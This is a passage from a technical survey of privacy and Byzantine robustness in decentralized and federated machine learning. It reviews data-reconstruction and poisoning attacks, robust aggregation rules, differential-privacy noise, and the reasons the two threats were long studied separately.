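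"On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning" concludes that no communication graph protects agents from each other as well as federated learning protects its participants. In a sparse graph, each model depends too much on its owner's data, while in a dense one, each attacker sees too many models.

An active attacker can also influence its neighbours. In a torus, each agent averages five models, so one neighbour supplies a fifth of the result. In federated learning with 36 participants, each supplies only a thirty-sixth.

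Pasquini and colleagues' "echo attack" exploits this influence. The attacker sends out an estimate of the victim's contribution instead of its own model. When the victim averages this in, its own data gain more weight, and its model starts to memorise individual records. On the torus, with photographs of a hundred kinds of object, the victim's generalization error averaged about ten times that of the other agents. Membership inference remained unusually accurate even after all the agents had agreed. The attacker needed no data and no knowledge of the learning task. A federated participant cannot carry out this attack, because it never sees anyone's individual contribution.

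Another attack gives the attacker complete control of a victim's model. In the five-agent example, E could make the ordinary average equal any number by allowing for the other agents' values. An attacker connected to all of a victim's neighbours can do the same with whole models, and so choose the model on which the victim computes its next gradient. Earlier research had shown that a malicious federated server can choose parameters that make a gradient reveal far more about individual records. Pasquini and colleagues used the same kind of control to reconstruct photographs from batches of 64. The attack works best if the attacker sees the neighbours' models before sending its own, but using their models from the previous round gives comparable results.

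Robust aggregation makes this attack harder. With self-centred clipping and the threshold used earlier, E can move A's model by at most 0.04 per round. But Pasquini and colleagues found in tests that self-centred clipping tends to increase the leakage from the echo attack. Clipping limits what an agent takes from all its neighbours, including the honest ones, so its model depends more on its own data. With a threshold of zero, each agent trains alone and sends its neighbours a model based entirely on its own records.

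### Two replies about passive attackers

Two later papers dispute the conclusion that removing the server doesn't improve privacy. Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, object that Pasquini and colleagues assume an honest server in some comparisons and an attacker connected to all its victims' neighbours in others. They argue that decentralized learning is meant for cases where no trusted server exists. They also consider the membership test unreliable, and got inconsistent results when they ran two such tests.

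Ji and colleagues measure leakage by mutual information, the average amount that the attacker's observations reveal about a gradient. In their proof, one curious agent sees its neighbours' gradients in full and nothing of the other agents' gradients. The average leakage per agent is then the leakage to a curious server multiplied by the graph's density, which is the share of all possible edges that the graph contains. A torus of 36 agents has a density of 4/35, so the average leakage is about 11% of the leakage to a server.

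However, this average combines four agents whose gradients are fully exposed with 31 whose gradients are not exposed at all. If every agent is curious, as Ye and colleagues assume, each agent's gradient is fully exposed to four others. The proof also leaves out the information that neighbours pass on from distant agents, which El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet used to reconstruct data from many steps away. Ji and colleagues' result therefore describes how much one curious agent can collect across a network, but Pasquini and colleagues were more concerned with what happens to the agents next to it. Both groups agree that federated learning leaks no more than decentralized learning if cryptography hides the individual updates and reveals only their sum.

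*Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies a training method in which agents exchange auxiliary variables instead of averaging models. These variables gradually force the local models to agree. If they start with enough randomness, attackers learn mainly how each gradient changes between rounds and the sum of the honest agents' gradients. Yu and colleagues prove that this reveals no more than ordinary federated learning, in which the attacker sees every individual gradient.

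In experiments by Yu and colleagues, the method had no privacy advantage for logistic regression, where a change in the gradient can reveal a record as completely as the gradient itself. Neural networks leaked less with the method, but this advantage shrank as more agents colluded and vanished when only one honest agent was left. Yu and colleagues suggest that different training methods and threat models may explain why they disagree with Pasquini and colleagues, and they consider a direct comparison difficult.

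Both replies assume that attackers follow the protocol, so they do not answer the active attacks.

### Slowing training to see more

A participant in federated learning, usually called a client, has less information because it sees only the global model. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (June 2025) examines whether a client can learn more by sending false updates, and calls such an attacker a "maliciously curious client".

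This participant wants to reconstruct the others' training data. It can send any update, and if the server excludes it, it may rejoin under another identity. It knows the global model, the number of participants and the batch size, but not the others' data, their updates or the server's aggregation rule. It also works alone, so it is much weaker than the usual omniscient coalition of Byzantine agents.

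The attacker compares two successive global models to calculate the combined gradient, then applies gradient inversion to it. The paper argues that this is easier when the model is poorly trained, so an attacker benefits from slowing the training down. It measures the reconstruction error as the root mean square difference between the private and the reconstructed data, and proves that in round k this error is at most of the order of

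ρ₀·Δ + ρ₁·σ + e₀

Here Δ is the square root of the fall in the loss since training began, σ is the level of privacy noise, and e₀ is the largest reconstruction error in the first round. The coefficients ρ₀ and ρ₁ grow with the number of rounds. If the model has changed little since the first round, its gradients have also changed little, so reconstruction cannot have become much harder. An attacker can keep Δ small by keeping the loss high.

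This is only an upper bound on the error. A smaller bound gives the attacker a better guarantee but does not prove that the actual error is smaller, and a large bound does not protect anyone. Because the bound always includes e₀, the theorem shows at most that poisoning can make later rounds about as revealing as the first. That still helps the attacker if participants use new records in each round.

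The experiments are more direct evidence. Ten participants trained convolutional networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures. In each round they took five local steps with batches of 100 images. One attacker only listened, while the others sent random updates, trained on altered images with false labels (a backdoor attack), or reversed the sign of the gradient. These were the final accuracies without any defence:

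| Dataset | Listening only | Random updates | Backdoor | Sign flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 81.4% | 68.5% | 57.3% | 48.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 72.5% | 56.6% | 59.4% | 46.7% |

All three forms of poisoning reduced the reconstruction error compared with listening, and sign flipping usually reduced it most. Even the best of these models was poorly trained, since small convolutional networks normally reach more than 98% accuracy on MNIST. The paper's argument implies that this poor training made reconstruction easier for every attacker. Sign flipping also did so much damage that the operator of a real system would probably notice.

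### Defences that backfire

In the same experiments, some defences helped the attacker. A misapplied defence improved the quality of the reconstructed images by 10 to 15% compared with no defence.

Robust aggregation can help a curious attacker reconstruct training data even if nobody sends false updates. With a listening attacker, using Krum instead of averaging made reconstruction easier and reduced accuracy on MNIST from 82.0% to 59.2%. Slower training may be part of the reason reconstruction was easier. Krum also shows the attacker one participant's gradient instead of a mixture of ten.

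The effect depended on the attack and the rule, and a rule that improved the model's accuracy did not necessarily protect the data. Against sign flipping on Fashion-MNIST, the median helped protect the data by increasing the reconstruction error. Against the same attack on MNIST, a rule called DnC, which removes outliers, raised accuracy from 49.5% to 58.0%. But reconstruction under sign flipping could be more successful with DnC than with no defence.

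Local noise also had mixed effects at the three levels tested (ε between 3.3 and 1.2). Stronger noise was associated with more accurate reconstructions during the first 20 rounds and began to hinder them only later. The paper's explanation is that noise slows training as well as hiding gradients. Adding noise to robust aggregation did not reliably solve the problem either, and combining noise with Krum consistently helped attackers that poisoned the training.

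These findings are consistent with differential privacy, which does not guarantee a larger average error in the reconstructed images. They are also hard to interpret, because the attack produces its images with an autoencoder, a network trained beforehand to turn short codes into images. The autoencoder may generate a plausible digit that resembles a private one even if the attacker has learned little about the private one. The error measure cannot distinguish this from a real leak, so a 10 to 15% improvement in image quality need not mean that the attacker learned 10 to 15% more.

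The evidence also comes from experiments with a single attacker, small networks and simple greyscale images, so it does not show how the attack would work on larger models. The paper claims to be the first, to its authors' knowledge, to analyse this threat, but earlier work had noted parts of it. *Dealing Doubt* (2024), a survey of gradient inversion, lists malicious participants that poison the global model or help a malicious server attack a victim.

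### Poisoning that leaves the model intact

An attacker can learn about a model's training data without ruining the model. *Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies federated participants that poison training to carry out membership inference. Such an attacker already has a record, for example a patient's file, and wants to know whether another participant trained on it.

The attacker sends updates that push the global model towards misclassifying a candidate record. If another participant has the same record with the correct label, that participant's training pushes the model back. If the model still classifies the record correctly, the attacker infers that another participant has it. Reconstruction attacks don't need a candidate record, but they have to recover far more information than whether someone has a particular record.

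Mo and colleagues' attacker hides its false update by mixing it with an ordinary one. It keeps the angle between its update and any honest update no larger than the largest angle between two honest updates. A robust rule may then discard an honest participant's update and keep the attacker's, hence the "scapegoat" in the title. The attacker knows all the honest updates in the strongest version of the attack, and only those of the participants it controls in a weaker version.

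In Mo and colleagues' experiments, the attack got past every existing robust rule they tried. They also propose a rule that discards updates whose direction differs too much from the others'. This rule made the attack less accurate but did not stop it.

A rule can be (f, κ)-robust and still fail here, because the definition allows an error proportional to the spread of the honest inputs, and this attacker stays within that spread. Researchers usually test robust rules by measuring the final model's accuracy, which would not reveal the problem because the attack is designed to leave that accuracy almost unchanged.

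## Why has most research studied the two threats separately?

Researchers who test robust rules rarely measure what those rules leak, and those who design privacy defences often assume that every agent follows the protocol. Ye and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no work on decentralized learning that addressed both threats. Two years later, *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* still described federated learning research as treating them mostly "as separate concerns", and in 2026 Touat and colleagues wrote that each threat had produced its own line of defences. The survey by Liu and colleagues covers both privacy and resistance to false messages, but in separate chapters, and the related surveys it lists mostly concentrate on one or the other.

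The separation is real but less complete than the 2023 remark suggests. Cryptographers had considered the two threats together decades earlier, and at least one system for learning without a server addressed both in 2018.

### Earlier work on both threats

Cryptographers also began with one kind of adversary at a time, but only briefly. In *MPC vs. SFE*, Beerliová-Trubíniová, Fitzi and colleagues write that the first general protocols for secure multiparty computation assumed either active or passive corruption, with a separate limit for each. Fitzi and colleagues credit Galil, Haber and Yung with first allowing both kinds in one model in 1987, the same year as the first general protocol. Chaum followed in 1989, and Dolev, Dwork, Waarts and Yung in 1993.

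Control theorists first studied the two threats separately, in work on consensus, where agents that each start with a number have to agree on a common one. In 2012 Huang and colleagues used differential privacy to protect the starting numbers, and in 2013 LeBlanc and colleagues worked out which sparse networks can reach agreement despite malicious agents. In *Resilient consensus for multi-agent systems subject to differential privacy requirements*, Fiore and Russo (2018) found that the privacy papers assumed no malicious agents and the papers on malicious agents didn't use differential privacy.

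Their own algorithm does both. Each non-faulty agent adds random noise to its number before sending it, and the noise shrinks over time so that the agents can settle on a value. Each receiver uses a form of trimmed mean to combine the numbers it gets. The algorithm tolerates f faulty agents if the network is (2f + 1)-robust, meaning that for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has a member that receives messages from at least 2f + 1 agents outside its group. Five agents in a complete graph meet this condition for f = 1, because the smaller of any two such groups has at most two members, and each member receives messages from at least three agents outside the group.

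This still falls short of learning, because the agents agree on a single number and each has only its starting value to protect. A learning agent sends a long list of parameters that depends on its data in a new way every round. *Privacy-Preserving Resilient Vector Consensus* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) points out that running the algorithm once for each parameter doesn't solve the problem. Suppose three honest agents hold (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If they take the median of each position separately, they settle on (0, 0, 0), which can't be a weighted average of their lists because the entries of any such average add up to one. The paper gives a private method that avoids this in expectation, and it describes the problem for lists of numbers as previously open.

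In federated learning, the two defences appeared separately in 2017. Blanchard and colleagues published Krum, and Bonawitz and colleagues published a way for a server to add up masked updates without seeing any of them. The first methods to combine the defences appeared around 2020. In *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (2020), participants split their gradients into secret shares for servers that do not collude, and the servers compute a robust rule on the shares. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) found only a handful of earlier papers that combined Byzantine robustness with differential privacy, and noted that several guaranteed privacy for each training step but not for the whole run.

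*Biscotti* (Shayan, Fung and colleagues, 2018), a system without a server, is the clearest exception to the 2023 remark. Its agents train a model through a blockchain, a shared record that every agent can read but none can rewrite alone. One committee screens noisy versions of the updates with a variant of Krum, and another adds up the original updates from secret shares. With 200 agents, Biscotti trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits in 267 minutes, about 14 times as long as a similar federated system took.

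However, Biscotti's adversary is weaker than a Byzantine agent. It controls at most 30% of the agents and poisons the training only by mislabelling one class of its data. Shayan and colleagues exclude backdoors and attackers that adapt to the defence. Their agents also share one global model stored in the blockchain, while each agent in Ye and colleagues' work keeps its own model. The claim that nobody had addressed both threats is therefore defensible for decentralized SGD against arbitrary messages, but not for learning without a server in general.

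More joint schemes soon followed. In *Brave*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) proposed a protocol in which participants sort their models without revealing them, and still called the combination "less studied". *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation for Decentralized Learning with Byzantine-Robustness* (2024) appeared three months later.

| Year | Field | Work | Threats addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Distributed computing | Lamport and colleagues | Byzantine |
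| 1987 | Cryptography | Galil, Haber and Yung | Both |
| 1989–1999 | Cryptography | Chaum; Dolev and colleagues; Fitzi and colleagues | Both |
| 2012 | Control theory | Huang and colleagues | Curious |
| 2013 | Control theory | LeBlanc and colleagues | Byzantine |
| 2017 | Federated learning | Blanchard and colleagues | Byzantine |
| 2017 | Federated learning | Bonawitz and colleagues | Curious |
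| May 2018 | Control theory | Fiore and Russo | Both, for single numbers |
| November 2018 | Learning through a blockchain | Shayan and colleagues | Both, with limited poisoning |
| 2020–2023 | Federated learning | *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning*; Allouah and colleagues | Both |
| 2023 | Decentralized SGD | Ye and colleagues | Both |
| 2024 | Learning without a server | Xu and colleagues; *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation for Decentralized Learning with Byzantine-Robustness*; Hu, Chen and colleagues | Both |
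| 2025–2026 | Learning without a server | *ImprovDML*; Touat and colleagues | Both |

In control theory and federated learning, the first papers on both threats together came three to six years after the first papers on each threat separately. Researchers usually solve simpler problems before combining them, which may explain some of the separation. But joint papers remained a small minority after that, possibly for several other reasons.

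### Different parent fields

The Byzantine agent comes from research on fault-tolerant computers, and the honest-but-curious agent from cryptography. Differential privacy began as a way to protect databases. Liu and colleagues place secure decentralized learning at the intersection of machine learning, decentralized optimization and the security of cyber-physical systems, such as power grids, in which computers control physical equipment. A researcher trained in one of these fields knows its adversary, proof techniques and journals, but would have to learn those of the other fields.

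The fields also use different words for similar things, which makes it harder to find related work. An agent that sends false messages may be called Byzantine, faulty, adversarial, malicious or actively corrupt, depending on the author.

However, cryptography is one of the parent fields, and it had joint models by 1987. Some researchers also worked on both threats. Cynthia Dwork, for example, co-authored both the 1993 paper on mixed corruption and the 2006 work that introduced differential privacy. Different origins can therefore explain why most newcomers to decentralized learning started with one threat, but not why the field took so long to combine them.

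### Guarantees in different units

A privacy theorem gives values of ε and δ, while a robustness theorem gives a learning error and a breakdown point. There is no obvious way to weigh one set of measures against the other. If one system guarantees ε = 1 with up to 10% Byzantine agents and another guarantees ε = 3 with up to 20%, neither is better on both measures. A paper about one threat avoids this difficulty because it can rank methods on a single scale.

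Allouah and colleagues showed that the quantities can nevertheless appear in one formula. They consider a server and n participants, f of them adversarial, each holding m records. The model has d parameters, and G measures how much the honest participants' data differ. Any method that is both differentially private and robust must then, under certain conditions, have an error of at least the order of

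d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is the price of privacy alone and the last is the price of robustness alone. The middle term appears only when a system needs both, and it contains ε as well as the share of adversarial participants. Learning error can therefore serve as the common unit.

Even with the formula, a hospital still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller ε, but it would face the same decision without any Byzantine agents. The difference in units makes results harder to compare, but it is a weak reason not to study the threats together.

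### Different assumptions in the proofs

Ye and colleagues point out a more technical obstacle, which is that the two kinds of proof often make different assumptions about gradients. Proofs of Byzantine robustness often assume that gradients are smooth, so a small change in the model changes the gradient only a little, and that their variance has an upper bound. These assumptions keep honest agents' messages close together, which makes a false message easier to detect. Proofs of differential privacy commonly assume an upper bound on the length of the gradients, because the noise has to cover the largest change that one record can cause.

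A loss function can satisfy one set of assumptions without the other. With the squared loss from the earlier examples, the gradient for a model x and a record a is x − a. Moving x by 0.1 changes the gradient by 0.1, so the gradient is smooth. Its variance over an agent's records equals the variance of the records, whatever x is. But it is unbounded, because x can be arbitrarily far from a. If the loss is instead the absolute difference between x and a, the gradient is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the record, so it is bounded, but it jumps between those values at the record and is not smooth.

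In practice, agents enforce the bound by clipping their gradients, which limits what each message reveals but interferes with robustness by slowing recovery from an attack. Suppose E's false value of 100 has pulled A's model to 20.84 under ordinary averaging. A has a single record of 1.05 and now trains alone with a step size of 0.1. Without clipping, the first gradient is 19.79, so A moves by almost 2 in the first step and comes within 1 of its record after 29 steps. If A clips its gradients to a length of 1, it moves by only 0.1 per step and needs 188 steps to get as close.

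Some earlier papers avoided this complication by setting the clipping threshold above the largest possible gradient, so clipping never happened. Ye and colleagues allow any threshold. When the threshold is below the largest possible gradient, their error bound has an extra term that grows with the square of the gap between the two and does not disappear with more training.

The assumptions are compatible, though awkward to combine. Ye and colleagues themselves cite several privacy papers that use all three, and Allouah and colleagues assume both bounded variance and bounded gradients. Bounded gradients imply bounded variance, because if no gradient is longer than C, their variance cannot exceed C².

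Ye and colleagues make two assumptions that are harder to reconcile, bounded gradients and a strongly convex loss. The gradients of a strongly convex loss grow without limit as the model moves away from its best value, so both assumptions can hold only if every honest agent's model stays within some limited region during training. Byzantine agents may try to push the models out of that region, and a joint proof would ideally show that the robust rule keeps them inside. These assumptions make joint theorems narrower or more work to prove, but they hardly explain why joint experiments were also rare.

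### Hiding messages and comparing them

A robust rule has to compare the agents' messages, which a privacy defence has to hide. Shayan and colleagues described the two solutions as "at tension" in 2018. If the agents publish their contributions, anyone can check them for poisoning but also analyse them for private data, whereas if they hide them, no one can hold an attacker accountable for what it sends.

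The example of the five agents shows why the usual defences conflict. IOS can discard E's value of 100 only because A sees all five numbers. If cryptography showed A only the average of 20.84, A might suspect that something was wrong, but it could not tell whose number to remove. If noise were added to each number instead, A could still compare them, but the honest numbers would be more spread out, making E's harder to detect.

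The conflict between the two kinds of defence has the most support of all the proposed reasons. Touat and colleagues call it fundamental, and Xu and colleagues make the same point about Krum and the trimmed mean, which expose everyone's models in order to remove false ones. Because of this conflict, a researcher could not simply combine the best defence from each literature.

Still, privacy and robustness are compatible goals, even though particular defences conflict. A robust rule needs the result of a comparison, and secure multiparty computation can produce that result without revealing the inputs to anyone, though it requires considerable computing and communication. The servers in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* do this with secret shares.

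Allouah and colleagues cite work showing that privacy and robustness support each other when participants trust the server and the privacy guarantee has to cover only the published model. Ye and colleagues note that noise makes a model less sensitive to a small number of poisoned records, which helps against attackers who tamper with data only at the start. However, the same noise makes it harder to recognise an agent that can send anything in every round. How strongly the defences conflict therefore depends on where the noise enters and what the attacker can do.

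### No server to divide the tasks

*Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* describes how researchers in federated learning chose defences according to whether the attacker was the server or a participant. Participants add noise to their updates or encrypt them to protect themselves from a curious server, while the server uses a robust rule to protect the model from Byzantine participants. This division makes it natural to study the two threats in separate papers.

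Without a server, every agent has to hide its data from the others while checking whether their models are false. The agents also have to bring their local models together, and Ye and colleagues stress that privacy noise makes this even harder when some agents are Byzantine. Touat and colleagues add that no one can act as a gatekeeper.

These difficulties may explain why joint work on decentralized SGD came about three years after joint work on federated learning. But if researchers separate the threats because federated learning has a server, decentralized learning should encourage them to study both together, since the same neighbour may spy on other nodes and sabotage training.

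The timeline doesn't fit neatly either, since Biscotti is older than the federated scheme of 2020. In Biscotti, Shayan and colleagues replaced the server by dividing its tasks among the agents. In every round, a lottery picks some agents to supply noise, others to screen updates and others to add them up. No agent may both screen and add up in the same round. An agent's chance of selection depends on its past contributions, so an attacker gains nothing by joining under many names. The lack of a server is therefore mainly an obstacle for networks in which agents communicate only with their neighbours and have no common record.

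### Settings where one threat seems to dominate

Researchers may also have focused on one threat because their application seemed to face only one. Malinovskii (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, describes two typical settings for federated learning. In one, a few identifiable organisations work together, such as hospitals improving medical imaging or banks detecting money laundering. In the other, millions of phones or sensors take part, often anonymously.

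Even vetted hospitals that train a model together need protection from corrupted updates as well as privacy. The need for privacy is clear because the law prevents them from pooling patient records. The other need is easier to miss because a hospital that sabotaged the model would risk its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit. But vetting does not prevent faults. Malinovskii lists broken hardware, poor connections and compromised datasets as sources of corrupted updates. A hospital would send harmful updates in good faith if its software attached the wrong diagnosis to its scans or an intruder had taken over its computers.

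A small group can also tolerate fewer faulty members, since one hospital among five is a fifth of the network. The guarantee that Xu and colleagues give for Brave requires more than 3f + 2 participants to tolerate f Byzantine ones, so it would not cover five hospitals if even one were Byzantine. Finding out how often such faults occur would require data from working consortia.

Open training on public data looks like the reverse case. Suppose volunteers train a language model on public web pages, and anyone with a suitable computer may join. The organisers can't vet the volunteers, so they have to expect false updates, but the web pages contain nothing that the volunteers need to hide from each other. Using public data also makes the Byzantine threat easier to handle. If the system assigns the pages, a second volunteer can recompute the first one's gradient on the same pages and compare the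 two, allowing for small rounding differences. Each check takes as much computation as the original gradient, so the system might check only a random sample.

The privacy threat returns when volunteers train on their own data, for instance to adapt the model to their emails or a company's documents. It can also arise with public pages if volunteers choose which ones to train on, because a gradient can reveal the choice, and a law firm or a journalist may want to keep it private.

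Federated learning on phones faces both threats from the start. Liu and colleagues mention Google's predictive keyboards as an application, and what people type is highly personal. According to Malinovskii, devices in such networks are often anonymous and some take part only once, so vetting them or checking their past behaviour does little to guard against false updates.

Researchers who recognise both threats do not always study them together. Malinovskii discusses privacy and Byzantine robustness as one challenge of federated learning, but lists them as two separate directions for future work.

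## What happens when privacy noise is combined with robust aggregation?

The most direct way to defend a decentralized network against both threats is for every agent to add noise to its model before sending it and combine the noisy models it receives using a robust rule. Each defence reduces accuracy somewhat on its own. Together they usually reduce it by more than the sum of their separate effects, because a robust rule's error grows with the differences between honest messages, and noise increases those differences.

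In the five-agent example, the honest models of A to D are 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2, with a variance of 0.0125. If each agent adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.25 to its model, the step size of 0.1 and clipping threshold of 1 used earlier give a privacy guarantee of about ε = 2 for a single round. The noise also raises the expected variance of the honest models to 0.0125 + ¾ · 0.25 = 0.2, sixteen times its original value. The factor is ¾ because the noise also moves the mean from which the variance is measured. An (f, κ)-robust rule guarantees only that its squared error is at most κ times this variance, so its output may now be four times as far from the honest mean.

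An attacker can use the wider spread that noise creates among the honest values. In the ALIE attack, E sent A a value about one and a half standard deviations above the average of B, C and D. That was 0.19 above the average without noise, and it is typically about 0.64 above with noise.

Noise alone does less lasting damage because it is as likely to be positive as negative, so much of it cancels out over many agents and rounds. E can push in the same direction every time, so its influence adds up.

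Larger models make the problem worse. Clipping limits a gradient's length to a fixed threshold regardless of model size, but the noise has the same variance in every parameter, so its typical length grows with the square root of the number of parameters. If the threshold is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per parameter, the noise is about as long as the longest permitted gradient in a model with a hundred parameters, and about a hundred times as long in a model with a million.

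### The combination in decentralized SGD

Ye and colleagues analysed this combination for decentralized SGD. In each round, a non-Byzantine agent takes four steps:

1. It draws B of its S records at random, computes a gradient for each, clips each gradient to length τ and averages them.
2. It takes a step of size α against this average.
3. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation C·α to every parameter and sends the noisy model to all its neighbours.
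4. It applies a robust rule to the noisy models it has received and its own noisy model.

Here C denotes the noise level, not the clipping threshold it denoted in earlier formulas. The noise shrinks with the step size because a smaller step reveals less about the gradient.

If τ is large enough that clipping never happens, the error that remains after long training is of the order of

(ρ² + χ²) · (φ² + C²)

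φ is the greatest length that a clipped gradient can have. The contraction constant ρ and the skewness χ² measure how far the robust rule is from ideal averaging among the non-Byzantine agents. Without Byzantine agents, both can be zero, and the models then converge to the exact optimum despite the noise. Otherwise the rule's imperfection multiplies the noise, so a better rule reduces the damage from the same amount of noise.

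This short formula leaves out the number of parameters, D, which multiplies C² in the full theorem. The classifier in Ye and colleagues' tests has 7,840 weights. Even at their lowest noise level, C = 0.2, D·C² is about 314, whereas φ² is 1. Constants aside, the noise therefore accounts for almost all of the lasting error in the bound.

The privacy loss after K rounds is

ε = 14φ²K/(C²S²) + (2φ/(C·S)) · √(14K · log(1/δ))

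Ye and colleagues summarise this as a loss of the order of φ²K/C², which is the first term with S treated as a constant. But with δ = 10⁻⁴, the first term is larger than the second only when ε exceeds about 74. At useful levels of privacy, ε is roughly proportional to 1/C, so halving ε requires about twice the noise level.

Keeping ε fixed requires C² to grow in proportion to the number of rounds. When there are no Byzantine agents, longer training averages out the extra noise almost as fast as it is added. But when there are, the product (ρ² + χ²) · C² keeps growing, so the two formulas together imply that beyond some point every further round increases the guaranteed error.

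### Tests with handwritten digits

Ye and colleagues ran the MNIST test described earlier, with ten non-Byzantine and two Byzantine agents, for 50,000 rounds. Each non-Byzantine agent held about 6,000 images of a single digit. They used four noise levels, with δ = 10⁻⁴:

| Noise level C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy loss ε | 4.72 | 3.04 | 2.24 | 1.77 |

At C = 0.2, the three robust rules performed as follows:

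| Attack | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three work well | Almost no change |
| Random messages, isolating or ALIE | All three do much better than ordinary averaging, but worse than with no attack | A further loss of accuracy |
| Sign-flipping or a similar attack | Trimmed mean and self-centred clipping are unstable; IOS works well | Trimmed mean and self-centred clipping fail; IOS works well |

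Raising the noise level lowered accuracy further, but the noise protected the data against one standard attack. Ye and colleagues surrounded an agent with curious neighbours and had it compute its gradients from a single image of a zero. The neighbours reconstructed the image when the agents used robust aggregation alone, but not when they also added noise.

These results fit the theory's ranking of the rules. The upper bounds on ρ² + χ² in this network were 0.11 for IOS, 2.06 for the trimmed mean and 2.77 for self-centred clipping. But the tests did not meet the theorems' conditions. The proof of consensus requires ρ to be below 0.04 here, while the upper bound on ρ for IOS is 1/3. Even that bound assumes that IOS removes every false message. If one gets through, Ye and colleagues' formula gives a bound of 15. The theorems also assume that the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where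 k is the round number. This was too fast in practice, so the tests used 0.9/√k.

The tests support the qualitative claim that noise does more harm under attack, and they show that the choice of aggregation rule matters a great deal. They don't show that the harm is proportional to ρ² + χ². The trimmed mean and self-centred clipping have different values of this sum but failed under the same attacks.

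A larger test with 70 non-Byzantine and 30 Byzantine agents gave the same ranking. However, ε rose to 53.44 at the same noise level of 0.2 because the 60,000 training images were divided among more agents. Each had about 857 images instead of 6,000, so a single image had more influence on what its agent sent. An ε of 53 allows an observation to be about 10²³ times as likely under one dataset as under another, which is no meaningful protection. Reducing ε to 4.72 again would take seven times the noise.

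The theory covers this network even less well. The lemma for IOS applies only if the neighbours that an agent may discard have a combined mixing weight below 1/3. The reported bound on ρ² is 0.287, which by Ye and colleagues' formula means that this weight reached about 0.35 for at least one agent, so the lemma does not apply.

### Other losses and other rules

Ye and colleagues' theorems require a strongly convex loss with bounded gradients, which excludes most neural networks. Hu and colleagues (2024) analysed nearly the same algorithm with self-centred clipping, under the name DP-SCC-PL, and weakened both assumptions for the convergence proof. They replace strong convexity with the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires half the squared length of the gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss. A loss that meets this condition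 need not be convex, but its gradient is zero only where the loss is lowest, so training cannot get stuck at a local minimum with a higher loss.

With a shrinking step size, the remaining error is at most of the order of

ρ² · (ϖ² + σ² + ζ²) + ϖ²

where ϖ² is the largest noise variance, σ² is the variance from sampling records at random and ζ² measures how much the agents' data differ. The three appear side by side in the brackets because all of them spread the honest models out, and a robust rule cannot tell one cause from another.

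The last ϖ² term remains even without Byzantine agents, whereas Ye and colleagues' bound has no such term. Both algorithms add noise to the messages in the same proportion to the step size, so the difference probably comes from the proofs rather than the algorithms.

Hu and colleagues' condition for consensus is twice as lenient, but the bound they can prove for the rule is still far too large to meet it. In a complete graph with 70 reliable and 30 Byzantine agents, the condition requires ρ to be below 0.03, while the bound for self-centred clipping with equal weights is about 1.8. Their privacy analysis again assumes bounded gradients, because the guarantee for a whole training run depends on them. In their test problem, the loss grows roughly with the square of the model's value, so its gradients are unbounded, and the guarantee applies only if the models stay within some limited range.

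The test used 100 agents and a one-parameter model. Hu and colleagues changed the network, the attack and the noise together, from a star with 10 Byzantine agents and a noise standard deviation of 0.001 to a complete graph with 30 Byzantine agents and a standard deviation of 0.1. The effect of the noise is therefore hard to separate from the effects of the network and the attack. A one-parameter model also can't show how the damage grows with model size.

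In *ImprovDML*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues try to improve both the robust rule and the measure of privacy. IOS and self-centred clipping only approximate an average of the non-Byzantine models, and their output may lie outside the range of all such averages. *ImprovDML* uses rules from consensus research whose output is always an exact weighted average of the non-Byzantine neighbours' models, which removes ρ from the error bound. However, the attackers can still influence the weights, so χ² remains and multiplies part of the noise. The rule also averages noisy models, and the noise widens the range of averages that the attackers can steer the output towards.

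For a model with d parameters, the rule requires an agent to have more than d + 1 neighbours for every Byzantine one among them. An agent training the MNIST classifier above would need more than 7,841 neighbours per Byzantine neighbour. Liu and colleagues tested *ImprovDML* with 14 robots, one of them Byzantine, and a tiny neural network with 17 parameters, counting the usual constants. Each neighbour of the Byzantine robot would therefore need more than 18 neighbours, but no robot can have more than 13. *ImprovDML* was more accurate than IOS with the same noise in this test, but its theorem doesn't explain why.

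For privacy, Liu and colleagues use concentrated geo-privacy, which makes two records harder to tell apart the more similar they are. It requires that for any two inputs x and x′, and every order α above 1, the Rényi divergence between what an attacker would see is at most

α · ρ · ‖x − x′‖²

This ρ is a privacy parameter, unrelated to the contraction constant. In the robot test, the same noise and messages gave ρ = 1.45 under this definition and ε = 865 under ordinary differential privacy, yet Liu and colleagues take the smaller number as evidence of a better tradeoff.

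At δ = 10⁻⁵, the new guarantee with ρ = 1.45 corresponds to an ordinary ε of about 0.8 for two records 0.1 apart and about 9.6 for two records 1 apart. The robots' data points lie in a square with sides of length 16, and ε is about 930 for points at opposite corners. The definition is reasonable if it is acceptable for an attacker to learn roughly where a point lies but not its exact position. It protects a medical record much less, because even an approximate version of the record may reveal the diagnosis.

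### Limits for systems with a curious server

Researchers know more about the limits of this combination in federated learning, where participants add noise to their gradients before a curious server screens them. In 2021, Guerraoui and colleagues conjectured that combining the defences was impractical because the batch of records used to compute each gradient would have to grow with the number of parameters. Allouah and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper on the trilemma that this analysis relied on a stricter robustness criterion than later researchers found necessary.

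They instead proved the lower bound given earlier, which applies to every private and robust method. With its terms regrouped, the error is at least of the order of

d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · [1/(ε²m²) + G²]

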